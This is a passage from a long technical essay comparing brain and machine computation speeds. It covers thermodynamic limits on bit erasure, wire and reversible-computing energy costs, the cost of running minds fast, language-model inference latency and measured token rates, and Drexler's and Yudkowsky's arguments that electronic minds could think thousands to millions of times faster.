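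The physicist David Wolpert explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that the formula Rolf Landauer published in 1961 covers only the simple case where both states are equally likely and the surroundings have a single temperature. In the more general version, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is kT times the drop in entropy. A bit that is nearly always 0 has little entropy to lose, so erasing it takes less energy.

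At the Landauer limit, the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 10²² bits a second. Wolpert accepted this as a rough upper bound but expected the real number to be far lower, since a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, come within about a factor of 100 of the limit. Wolpert estimated that silicon computers use 10 million to 100 million times the minimum energy.

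By Lennie's energy budget, a spike in the human cortex uses about 40 femtojoules for each synapse it reaches, or 14 million times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2 per bit. How wasteful that is depends on how many bits a synapse has to process when a spike arrives, and on whether kT ln 2 is a realistic estimate of the energy needed per bit.

### Must a reliable bit cost more?

Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Cannell thinks the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the limit for a machine of its size, because real computers must use energy for more than erasing bits.

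A stored bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or random heat will flip it. For a barrier of energy E, the chance of a flip is roughly

p ≈ e^(−E/kT)

With a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts, the bit goes wrong about 2% of the time. With 1 electronvolt, or about 39 kT, it goes wrong about once in 10¹⁷ operations. At that rate, a chip with ten billion transistors that each switch a billion times a second would still make more than a hundred errors every second, which is too many. An ordinary circuit dissipates the whole energy of a bit whenever it changes the bit, so Cannell puts the realistic energy per change at around 1 electronvolt, more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

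Cannell also argues that a synapse does much more than process one bit. It multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, using a flow of charged particles whose number fluctuates at random. If the average number is N, the typical fluctuation is about √N, so the signal can have about √N distinguishable levels. A precision of 8 bits requires 256 levels and thus about 65,000 particles, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. At roughly 0.06 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, or a femtojoule. For the whole brain, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

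This estimate depends heavily on the 8 bits of precision. Each bit removed cuts the number of particles by a factor of four. Cannell cites measurements showing that synapses in the hippocampus have about 5 bits of precision, which would require only about a thousand particles. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits but expects the most precise ones to use most of the energy.

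*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, argues in reply that the energy that keeps a bit stable doesn't have to turn into heat when the bit changes. A machine can recover most of it, and thermodynamics requires only kT ln 2 to be lost, however reliable the bit is. Thermodynamics also doesn't require a multiplication to use an analogue flow of particles. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, which at the limit releases about 0.3 electronvolts as heat, about a 20,000th of Cannell's figure.

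Cannell answered that the essay was about conventional computers, which discard the energy of their bits. Brains and all commercial processors work this way. Cannell conceded that the words "limits for conventional computation" should have appeared more often. On this reading, the two writers disagree much less about physics than about which future machines are worth considering.

They did disagree about one physical question, whether a machine can reliably erase a single bit using much less than 40 kT of energy. In *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil simulated a particle with two possible states, representing 0 and 1. The procedure first lowers the barrier between the states. It then raises the energy of the 1 state slowly, so that the particle has time to slip into the 0 state before much energy goes into lifting it, and finally raises the barrier again. In the simulation,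 the chance of success approached certainty with an energy loss on the order of kT.

Cannell objected that moving the barrier is itself an operation on a bit and should require another 40 kT of energy. DaemonicSigil replied that the barrier moves the same way whatever the bit's value, so its motion leaves no information to erase. That reply seems right, and experiments support it. In 2012, physicists used a laser to trap a microscopic bead that served as a one-bit memory, and the heat from erasing it approached kT ln 2 as they slowed the process.

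Mike Frank, a reversible computing specialist whose work both sides had cited, joined the discussion of *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. He had once written that any reliable, irreversible device must lose about 40 kT per operation, but explained that he meant conventional circuits. Erasing a bit with less energy is possible in theory, but it generally takes longer. Most analyses also ignore the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial.

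The Landauer limit therefore allows machines far more energy-efficient than the brain. It may not be possible to build one that is also fast, because the methods of erasing a bit that use the least energy are slow.

### The energy needed to send a bit along a wire

Cannell argues that sending signals along wires also accounts for much of the energy used. *Brain Efficiency* treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that use up to 1 electronvolt apiece to pass a bit on. That gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 10 if the signal is weaker and the circuit corrects the resulting errors. Real wires on chips fall in this range. By the same reasoning, the brain's wiring needs about a watt. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* estimates that a nerve impulse uses about 5 femtojoules per millimetre, slightly less than Cannell's lower figure.

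The tile model drew the strongest criticism. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* invited readers to test Cannell's technical claims, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced four winners in July 2023. One winner, Steven Byrnes, considered a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal travels so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Neighbouring parts never hold different bits, so the wire does not copy the bit from one nanometre to the next.

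Another winner, spxtr, calculated the losses in a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. If a transmitter sends 1 watt at 5 gigahertz into the cable, more than 0.9 watts turn into heat on the way. Given the thermal noise, the remaining signal could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is then 0.05 femtojoules per bit and millimetre, about 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. The calculation leaves out the electronics at each end, and such a cable is far too thick to connect transistors, but it refutes the idea that sending a bit through each nanometre of wire must use some minimum amount of energy.

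Ordinary circuit theory explains why Cannell's figure fits real chips anyway. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* estimated the capacitance of a chip's wires at about 0.13 picofarads per millimetre. Charging a millimetre of wire to 1 volt therefore takes CV² = 130 femtojoules. Chips use such high voltages because transistors need them. A signal of about a millivolt would stand out from the thermal noise in a wire and take a million times less energy. Using it would require either switches that respond to a millivolt or a tiny, efficient amplifier at every receiver, and nobody makes these on the scale of a processor.

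The prize's organiser, who had at first found Cannell's view persuasive, concluded that the tile model "seems likely invalid" but that many of the points about design trade-offs were sensible. The organiser was a self-described layman and rewarded new technical arguments, so the result is not an expert verdict. Still, the objections based on coaxial cable and the standard capacitance formula are hard to answer. Cannell's estimate describes how engineers build chips now but gives little evidence about what physics permits.

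### Reversible computing

Reversible computing avoids most erasures. An AND gate loses information, because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough extra output to reconstruct its inputs. When a reversible computer finishes a calculation, it copies the answer and then runs the steps backwards, which returns its working memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

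The circuit also has to move its charge gently. Suppose a load with capacitance C charges to a voltage V through a resistance R, at a steady current over a time t. The current is CV/t, and the heat produced is

I²Rt = (RC/t) × CV²

Doubling the charging time halves the heat. For a load of 1 femtofarad charged to 1 volt through 10,000 ohms, the time constant RC is 10 picoseconds. An ordinary gate that charges this load from a fixed supply wastes 0.5 femtojoules as heat. Charging it over 10 nanoseconds wastes 0.001 femtojoules, 500 times less, but takes about a thousand times as long.

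The superconducting processor MANA uses the same principle, and its switching energy is half the room-temperature Landauer limit. But MANA runs at 4.2 kelvin, where the limit is 70 times lower, and cooling it takes more energy than the low switching energy saves.

In reversible computing, the energy per operation rises in proportion to speed, so power rises with the square of speed. A reversible machine that thinks ten times faster uses ten times the energy for the same thought and a hundred times the power.

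Wolpert doubts that reversible computing saves any energy, because a computer has to erase its stored results and old input before it can start again. Running the steps backwards clears the intermediate results, so the objection applies mainly to inputs and answers. Erasing those could still take a lot of energy for a mind that takes in new sights all day and forgets most of them.

Cannell's doubts about reversible computing, set out in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, concern noise. A conventional circuit restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, which removes small errors before they grow. In a reversible circuit the errors build up, and correcting them means erasing bits, which uses energy. Reversible machines must also be larger or slower to avoid erasing bits mid-calculation. Frank is more hopeful but agrees that much work remains before reversible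 computing can be called practical.

### Power and energy per thought

A faster machine can use more power without using more energy per thought. In Cannell's scaling, an hour of human thinking takes 10 watts for 3,600 seconds, or 36,000 joules. A machine a thousand times faster uses 10 kilowatts for 3.6 seconds, and one a million times faster uses 10 megawatts for 3.6 milliseconds, so both also use 36,000 joules. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs a tenth of a cent each time.

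Speed also spreads the price of the hardware over more thinking. If a machine costs H dollars an hour to own, runs n times as fast as a brain and uses e dollars of energy for an hour's worth of human thought, the cost of that thought is

cost = H/n + e

If H is $10, the hardware adds $10 to each hour of thought at brain speed but only one cent at a thousand times that speed. Larger power supplies and cooling systems would offset part of the saving. But as long as the energy per operation stays constant, the owner of a machine with a circuit for every synapse has good reason to run it fast.

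For a reversible machine, e grows with speed. If it equals b × n, the total cost is lowest at

n = √(H/b)

where the owner spends equal amounts on hardware and energy. With H at $10 and b at a thousandth of a cent, the best speed is a thousand times that of a brain, and an hour of thought costs two cents.

The economist Robin Hanson explores such an economy in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future where emulations of human brains do most of the work. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range, so an hour of thinking, as the emulation experiences it, would cost about the same whether it runs fast or slowly. He guesses that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times as fast as a person.

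Cannell considers graphics processors (GPUs) less suited to fast minds. A network the size of a brain would need the memory of about a thousand GPUs. At each step, the GPUs would have to fetch about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths from memory chips about 3 centimetres away, which takes about 3 kilojoules. A single mind running at a hundred steps a second would use 300 kilowatts for these fetches alone. If a thousand copies of the mind ran in sync and shared each fetch, this would fall to 300 watts per copy. On this kind of hardware, a thousand minds at ordinary speed therefore use much less power than a single mind that is a thousand times faster.

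Cannell goes further and says that adding GPUs would only add copies, without making any of them faster. This seems too strong, because if the connection strengths were spread over ten times as many GPUs, each would have a tenth as much to fetch per step. Steps could then get shorter until messages between the GPUs took up most of the time.

Several critics thought the brain-sized machine's energy use mattered little either way. One commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* pointed out that if a server matched a human worker and used a thousand times the power of a brain, its electricity would still cost less than the local minimum wage. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running such a 20-kilowatt server would cost $2 an hour. Cannell replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million of these servers. Energy would limit how much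 machines could think in total long before it made an individual thought expensive.

### Signal delay and the size of the machine

Light covers 10 centimetres in a third of a nanosecond. A signal in a fast axon, travelling at 100 metres a second, takes a millisecond, so light is three million times faster. Cannell puts electrical signals in wires at roughly half the speed of light, which makes them about 1.5 million times faster than the axon's. Cannell also notes that in both brains and computers, the fastest signals cover about 10 centimetres in one step.

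If a sped-up brain is to behave like the original, its signal delays must shrink by the same factor as everything else. A machine of width L, with signals that travel at speed v, can match an axon that takes a millisecond to cross the brain only up to a speed-up of

S = 0.001 s × v / L

| Width of the machine | Time for light to cross it | Highest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.33 ns | 3 million |
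| 1 m | 3.3 ns | 300,000 |
| 10 m | 33 ns | 30,000 |
| 100 m | 0.33 µs | 3,000 |
| 1 km | 3.3 µs | 300 |

These limits assume the machine must match the fastest axons. A more typical thin axon, at 5 metres a second, takes 20 milliseconds to carry a signal 10 centimetres. A machine that only had to match such axons could run 20 times faster than the table shows, or be 20 times wider at the same speed. Designers could also reduce delays by grouping parts of the network that exchange many signals.

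In existing machines, most of the delay usually comes from the electronics that send and receive messages, rather than from distance. Spikes take 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to get from one BrainScaleS-2 chip to another, long enough for light to travel 270 to 390 metres. With a delay of 1.3 microseconds, the same formula gives a maximum speed-up of about 770.

Cannell estimates that the brain could hold the same number of synapses at about a tenth of its radius, or at the very most a hundredth. Shrinking the radius tenfold would cut signal delays and the energy used in wires tenfold, but the surface would shrink a hundredfold while the synapses gave off as much heat as before. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* replied that coolant can carry the heat to a radiator much larger than the computer. However, the coolant needs channels, which push the machine's parts further apart.

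A rough calculation shows how heat and distance together limit speed. If layers of chips sit a centimetre apart and each gives off a million watts per square metre, as before, a machine with brain-like efficiency that runs n times as fast as a brain has a volume of 10⁻⁷ × n cubic metres. If the machine is a cube, a larger n makes it wider, so light takes longer to cross it, while the delay that the crossing time has to match gets shorter. The crossing time equals that delay at a speed-up of about 720,000, when the cube is 42 centimetres wide and uses 7 megawatts.

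If each operation took a thousand times as much energy as in the brain, the highest speed-up would fall only to about 130,000. The cube would be just 2.3 metres wide but would use 1.3 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies. It would need about six cubic metres of cooling water a second if the water warmed by 50 °C. Inefficient hardware increases power use far more than it lowers the top speed. The estimate leaves out electronic delays, which would lower both speeds.

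### A multiplier for every connection

The engineer who commented on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* described a more concrete design, in which an AI chip would have a separate multiplier for each connection, just as the brain has separate hardware for each one. A GPU instead uses the same multipliers for one set of connections after another.

An H100 does the work of about 564,000 multipliers, each completing one multiplication and addition per tick of a 1.755-gigahertz clock. Giving each of a language model's 175 billion connection strengths its own multiplier would take 310,384 times as much silicon as one H100. The engineer's factor of one to two million compares this machine with a brain running at 1 to 2 kilohertz.

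Ege Erdil, who wrote the essay, replied that a chip of that kind would be too large to share one fast clock. His example had 10¹⁵ multipliers and covered about 2 square kilometres. Light takes over 3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a common clock could not run much above 300 kilohertz, only 300 times the brain's rate of 1 kilohertz. The engineer's design is thousands of times smaller, so this limit does not apply to it. At 1,000 square millimetres each, 310,384 H100s cover about 310 square metres, a square less than 18 metres on each side. By Erdil's rule, hardware covering that area could share a clock of about 17 megahertz, or 17,000 times the brain's rate.

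The engineer answered that the machine would be built from perhaps 10,000 chips with separate clocks, connected by optical links, rather than as one chip with one clock. Each cluster of chips would compute one layer of the network. A signal would take many clock cycles to travel between clusters, but this would not slow the clocks. Erdil pointed out that the delay until the final result would be much the same either way, since later layers have to wait for earlier ones.

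To show that the delay could still be short, the engineer considered a person who responds to an event in 300 milliseconds. Subtracting the time signals spend in the nerves leaves about 187 milliseconds for the brain, enough for 187 layers at 1 kilohertz. The machine would need about ten clock cycles per layer, one for the multiplications and nine for everything else, or 1,870 in all. To respond a million times faster than the person, it would have to complete them in about 300 nanoseconds, which requires a 6.25-gigahertz clock.

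That is more than three times the H100's clock rate. At 1.755 gigahertz, the 1,870 cycles take 1.07 microseconds, so the machine would respond about 280,000 times as fast as the person. The engineer also allowed for only a metre of optical fibre. If 310 square metres of chips lay flat, split among 187 layers, each layer would be about 1.3 metres wide. Light would take about 0.8 microseconds to cross them all, reducing the speed-up to about 160,000. Stacking the chips would shorten the path but make them harder to cool.

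Ten cycles per layer is optimistic too. Each artificial neuron in a large model adds up thousands of products, and adding 10,000 numbers in pairs takes 14 successive rounds. A machine built this way might still be tens of thousands of times faster than a person at a task that needs only 187 layers.

When the machine works on a single chain of thought, only one of its 187 layers is busy at any moment, so most of its silicon would sit idle. Other minds could use the idle layers. If all the multipliers worked at once and each used as much power as it does in an H100, the machine would draw about 217 megawatts. The engineer expects companies to keep building slower systems that share their hardware, because these bring in more revenue from the same silicon and power.

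## AI systems in use: how fast language models produce thoughts in sequence

Nobody has built a machine with a multiplier for every connection. The language models that people use run on chips that reuse each multiplier for many connections, and in late October 2026 the most capable models produced about 60 to 140 tokens a second. AI chips run at one or two gigahertz, so each token takes on the order of ten million clock cycles.

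### Why tokens come one at a time

A language model takes a text and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 to 250,000 tokens, according to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024). A program uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The next run cannot begin until the program has picked a token, because every later probability depends on that choice. Processing a user's question is quicker because all its tokens exist from the start, so the model can work on them in parallel.

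Each run of the model, called a forward pass, sends the numbers that represent the text through a stack of layers, often about a hundred. Each layer multiplies them by large matrices of weights and needs the output of the layer before it. Jacob Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022) counts about two matrix multiplications per layer that must happen in sequence, or 100 to 200 in a typical pass. At one pass per token, a 1,000-token answer therefore takes 100,000 to 200,000 matrix multiplications in sequence.

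### Erdil's estimate for the A100

In January 2024, Erdil turned this count into a speed as part of the case in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* against inferring fast thought from clock rates. The estimate uses Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, at 1.41 gigahertz. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes this chip about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 clock cycles, because it has to start a program and fetch data. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the arithmetic units busy takes at least 100 microseconds or so. With 100 layers and two multiplications in each, a forward pass takes

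200 × 100 µs = 20 ms

which gives 50 tokens a second and about 28 million clock cycles per token.

The 100 microseconds is needed only to use the chip efficiently, and a company could choose to waste some of the chip's capacity to gain speed. At 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same pass would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second. Erdil's figure is therefore best read as the speed at which a company could run the model economically on the chips of the time. How close a chip can get to 1,100 tokens a second depends largely on its memory.

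### Memory reads and messages between chips

A graphics processor keeps the weights in memory chips beside it. In the simplest kind of model, it has to read all of them for every token, so

time per token ≥ size of the weights / memory bandwidth

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates how fast an A100 can run a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each. Reading all 14 gigabytes of weights for each token, at 2,039 gigabytes a second, takes about 7 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 145 tokens a second. The arithmetic units could process more than 20,000 tokens a second, so with a single user they are idle over 99% of the time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to a compressed model with 8 billion weights on a phone and gets a limit of about 19 tokens a second.

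Several chips can share the reading, but they then have to combine their partial results after each multiplication and wait for one another. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derived a simple formula for the total. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers and needs four of these exchanges in each. On N H100s, the time per token is roughly

0.64 ms × (√N − 1) + 42 ms / N

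The first term is the time spent on exchanges and the second is the time spent reading weights.

| Number of H100s | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower. Near that number, doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by about 20%, while halving the delay of each exchange between chips shortens it by more than a third.

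How fast such a system could run depends on the assumed delays. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research division, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) assume 1.5 microseconds per exchange among 128 chips and calculate that Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights, could then write 776 tokens a second for one user. Erdil's more detailed model uses delays from Nvidia's communication software: at least 6.8 microseconds for each exchange, plus about 4 to start each multiplication. Over Llama's 126 layers, these delays add up to 5.4 milliseconds per token, so Llama could not exceed 190 tokens a second even with infinitely fast memory, unless it produced several tokens per pass.

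The Nvidia figure describes what hardware might allow, and Erdil's is closer to what engineers could get from standard software. Engineers are trying to close the gap. *flash-comm* (2026), for example, tests a way to shorten exchanges among up to eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Davies and colleagues expect that faster memory and exchanges of about a microsecond would allow more than 2,000 tokens a second per user. They think reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or algorithms that do more of the work in parallel.

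### Faster chips and guessed tokens

Chip designers can avoid the delay of slow memory by storing the weights on the processor itself. Groq's chips read their own memory at up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times the H100's rate, but each holds only about 230 megabytes. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights would need more than 300 of them. In data from 2024, Erdil found that Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia chips. This agrees with the formula, in which the shortest possible time per token is inversely proportional to the cube root of the bandwidth.

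Cerebras makes a processor out of a whole silicon wafer, as the Heidelberg group did for BrainScaleS-1, so more of the messages stay on the silicon. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) claims more than 1,000 tokens a second on this hardware for a reduced version of a programming model. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gives up to 750 tokens a second for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are companies' own figures, as Er works for Cerebras.

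In 2026 Taalas, a Canadian start-up, built the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of a chip. It claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, or one every 59 microseconds. The model is small by current standards, and switching to a different one requires making a new chip.

Speculative decoding speeds up a model on any hardware. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one forward pass. The large model can process these tokens in parallel because they already exist, just as it does with the tokens of a user's question. The program keeps the tokens before the first one that fails the check, replaces that one and starts again. The check is designed so that the text has the same statistical properties as if the large model had generated every token itself.

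Suppose the large model takes 20 milliseconds per pass, the small one takes 2, and each guess has an 80% chance of passing. With four guesses per round, a round takes 20 + 4 × 2 = 28 milliseconds. By Erdil's formula, it yields an average of

(1 − 0.8⁴) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 2.95 tokens

That is 9.5 milliseconds per token, about half the original time. In Erdil's full model, speculative decoding also doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token.

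### Measured speeds and the price of going faster

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes their speeds and their scores on its own intelligence index. The figures below come from its *LLM Leaderboard* in late October 2026. The effort setting controls how long a model reasons before it answers. The last column includes that reasoning and an answer of about 500 tokens.

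| Model and effort setting | Intelligence score | Tokens per second | Seconds to a complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 59 | 83 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | 97 | 649 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | 79 | 244 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, maximum | 54 | 140 | 415 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum | 36 | 234 | 329 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | 80 | 11 |
| K2 Horizon 375B A23B | 18 | 681 | 6 |
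| Celeris-1 | Not listed | 1,663 | 0.8 |

The ten highest-scoring entries ran at 62 to 140 tokens a second, only 1.2 to 2.8 times Erdil's figure from January 2024. The models have changed a great deal since then, and their makers seem to have used most of the hardware improvements to make answers better or cheaper rather than faster. Models that run much faster tend to score much lower.

Customers can pay for more speed. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it charged $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Users paid six times as much for up to 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists later prices of $40 for Opus 5.5 and $80 for Claude Fable 5.2. The same 2.5-fold gain would take Opus 5.5 from 80 to 200 tokens a second, though Anthropic notes that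 fast mode mainly raises the output rate rather than shortening the wait for the first token.

The leaderboard does not list fast modes, but Er compares GPT-5.6 Sol with speeds that Artificial Analysis measured. Those ratios imply that Claude Opus 4.8 produces about 150 tokens a second in fast mode. OpenAI's priority tier for GPT-5.5 costs 2.5 times the standard rate, but SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* warns that priority and fast mode are different products.

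Erdil's model gives a rough idea of how much customers value speed. It matches the prices and speeds on offer in 2024 only if the value of a token rises with about the cube of the rate at which it arrives. A token delivered 2.5 times faster would then be worth almost 16 times as much, so even a sixfold price could be worth paying. This estimate is an average inferred from a few providers' choices, and someone who leaves a program running overnight would have little reason to pay extra.

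### Why copies are cheaper than speed

A fast mode costs more mainly because fewer users can share the hardware. Once a chip has read a weight from memory, it can use that weight for many conversations with a little more arithmetic. In the A100 example, about 150 users could share each read before arithmetic became the bottleneck. The chip's total throughput would rise from 145 to around 22,000 tokens a second, but each user would still get at most 145. Cannell had this sharing in mind when comparing a thousand copies of a mind with one that runs a thousand times faster.

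Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 70B, running on 128 chips, could write 2,059 tokens a second for a single user. If users accepted 1,913 tokens a second, about 7% less, the system could produce nearly 30 times as many tokens in total for the same power. Most services trade away much more speed for efficiency. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives a usual target of 50 to 100 milliseconds per token for interactive use, which is 10 to 20 tokens a second and still faster than people read.

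A company with enough chips can run a thousand copies of a model at 100 tokens a second each, for a total of 100,000 tokens a second. But if a proof takes 50,000 tokens and each token depends on the ones before it, a single copy still needs 500 seconds to write it, and the other copies can't speed it up. They can try different proofs at the same time, and one of them may succeed where most fail or find a shorter route.

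### Compared with human speech, reading and typing

People produce language slowly. Dhakal and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, recorded 168,000 volunteers copying sentences at an average of 52 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. The table converts words to tokens using the usual rule of thumb of 0.75 English words per token.

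| | Words per minute | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing copied sentences | 52 | 1.2 |
| Speaking | about 150 | 3.3 |
| Reading silently | 238 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 3,600 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware (company figure) | about 34,000 | 750 |

At 80 tokens a second, a model writes about 15 times as fast as a person reads, 24 times as fast as a person speaks and nearly 70 times as fast as a person types. A rate of 50 tokens a second, which Erdil described as not far from human reading speed, is more than nine times Brysbaert's average for reading. All these ratios are far smaller than the factor of ten million between neurons and clock rates.

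Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured human output in bits so that they could compare very different activities. They based each figure on how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time and how predictable the actual ones were. A typist who writes 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for speaking, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. By comparison, the senses take in around a billion bits a second.

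By the same measure, a model that writes 60 words a second produces about 300 bits a second, 30 times the human rate. But Zheng and Meister's estimate counts only the choices that matter to the task, leaving out fine muscle control and any thinking that doesn't affect what the person does. Someone who thinks about a chess position for ten minutes and then moves one pawn would be credited with only a few bits.

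### How much thinking goes into a token

A language model uses roughly the same amount of computation on every token, whereas a person may pause for an hour over one sentence. Many tokens need little thought, which is why speculative decoding works: a much smaller model can often guess what a large one will write. Erdil found that 70% to 90% of these guesses passed the large model's check in tests on the Llama models. The tokens the smaller model gets wrong might include the one that chooses the method for a proof. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens can hold more text in one model than in another.

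Language models do a fixed amount of computation per token, so models that reason before answering do more by writing more tokens. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 took less than 5 seconds to start its answer at low effort. At maximum effort it took 644 seconds, almost 140 times as long, although it wrote slightly more tokens per second. Its intelligence score rose from 35 to 58. If it reasoned at the same rate as it answered, it generated about 62,000 tokens before starting its answer. A person would need more than five hours to say the equivalent 47,000 words aloud, though nobody would solve a problem that way, and many of the model's words may have been repetition or false starts.

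The steps within a forward pass can also be compared with steps in the brain. At 80 tokens a second, a model spends 12.5 milliseconds on each token, close to the roughly ten milliseconds of a single step in the brain. If it carries out 200 matrix multiplications in a row in that time, each takes about 60 microseconds, so its steps are some 160 times shorter than the brain's. A model that needed 160 times as many steps as a person for the same thought would be no faster. The number of steps a model needs probably varies by task and cannot be determined from tokens per second.

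## The argument from fast components to fast thinking

Language models write only tens of times faster than people speak, but that does not show how fast a machine could think. Several writers have tried to estimate this from the speed of electronic components. The argument is about forty years old. The estimates range from ten thousand to more than ten million times human speed.

### The million-fold claim

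K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, gave a version of the argument in the fifth chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986). Synapses take thousandths of a second to respond, and experimental electronic switches were already about a hundred million times faster. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. Because signal speed would limit the device, Drexler used the smaller factor and concluded that a brain-like electronic device would work about a million times faster than a brain. If molecular machines could make the device smaller than a cubic centimetre, the shorter wires would raise the factor above ten million.

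Drexler thought that only cooling might slow such a machine down. His book describes a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that runs a million times faster than a brain and uses 15 megawatts. Three tonnes of water flow through channels in the block each minute, which is enough to absorb the heat while warming by about 72 °C. But this design, like Cannell's machine of similar power, assumes that the device uses no more energy per operation than a brain does.

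Eliezer Yudkowsky added an argument from thermodynamics in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Yudkowsky put the energy of one synaptic operation at about 15 femtojoules, more than a million times the Landauer limit (the minimum energy needed to erase a bit), and argued that a brain could therefore compute a million times faster without being smaller or colder and without reversible computing. This may be physically possible, but the known ways of erasing a bit for close to the minimum energy are slow.

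In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book that warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares started from transistors that already exist. These can switch billions of times a second, while unusually fast neurons, by the book's figure, spike about a hundred times a second. Their raw ratio of ten million is the same as Bostrom's. They argue that even if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one spike, a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster than a person.

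### A thousand operations per spike

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the thousand operations in a supplement on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They first imagine a machine that records only whether each neuron is firing and uses fixed circuits to determine which neurons fire next. It would run at the full speed of its transistors, but they doubt that it could do a brain's work, because real spikes rise and fall at different speeds and fixed circuits could not learn.

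They therefore allow hundreds of transistors to represent the strength of one spike. As the spike travels, it might interact with its surroundings 999 times, with each interaction affecting the next, so these transistors would have to change state about a thousand times in sequence. With t_neural for the duration of a neural step, D for the number of operations in sequence and t_op for the time each one takes,

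speed-up = t_neural / (D × t_op) = 0.01 s / (1,000 × 10⁻⁹ s) = 10,000

The result depends heavily on D:

| Operations in sequence per neural step | Time at 1 ns each | Speed-up over a 10 ms neural step | Speed-up over a 1 ms neural step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 ns | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 µs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 ms | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 ms | 1 | 0.1 |

Even with a D of 100,000, the machine would still be a hundred times faster than a brain with 10-millisecond steps. But the formula gives the speed of thought only if all of the following are true:

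- The machine's components are much faster than neurons.
- The machine can reproduce a neural step with a limited number of operations in sequence.
- It has enough components to do the rest of the work in parallel.
- Communication between the components keeps up with them.
- Somebody knows what the components should compute.

### How much faster the components are

Transistors are clearly faster than neurons, although the book's figure for neurons is too low as a limit on firing rates. Some neurons in the cerebellum can fire a thousand times a second, at least briefly. But the argument depends on how long a neural step takes, which in the cortex is probably around 10 milliseconds, so a hundred steps a second is a reasonable figure for thinking.

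The phrase "transistor operation" could mean a single switching event or a whole clock cycle. A thousand cycles of a 1-gigahertz clock take a microsecond, which gives the book's factor of 10,000. If a gate takes 10 picoseconds to switch, a thousand gates switching one after another take 10 nanoseconds, which would make the machine a million times faster than a brain. So if Yudkowsky and Soares mean single switching events, their estimate is conservative by a factor of about a hundred.

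### Total and serial operations

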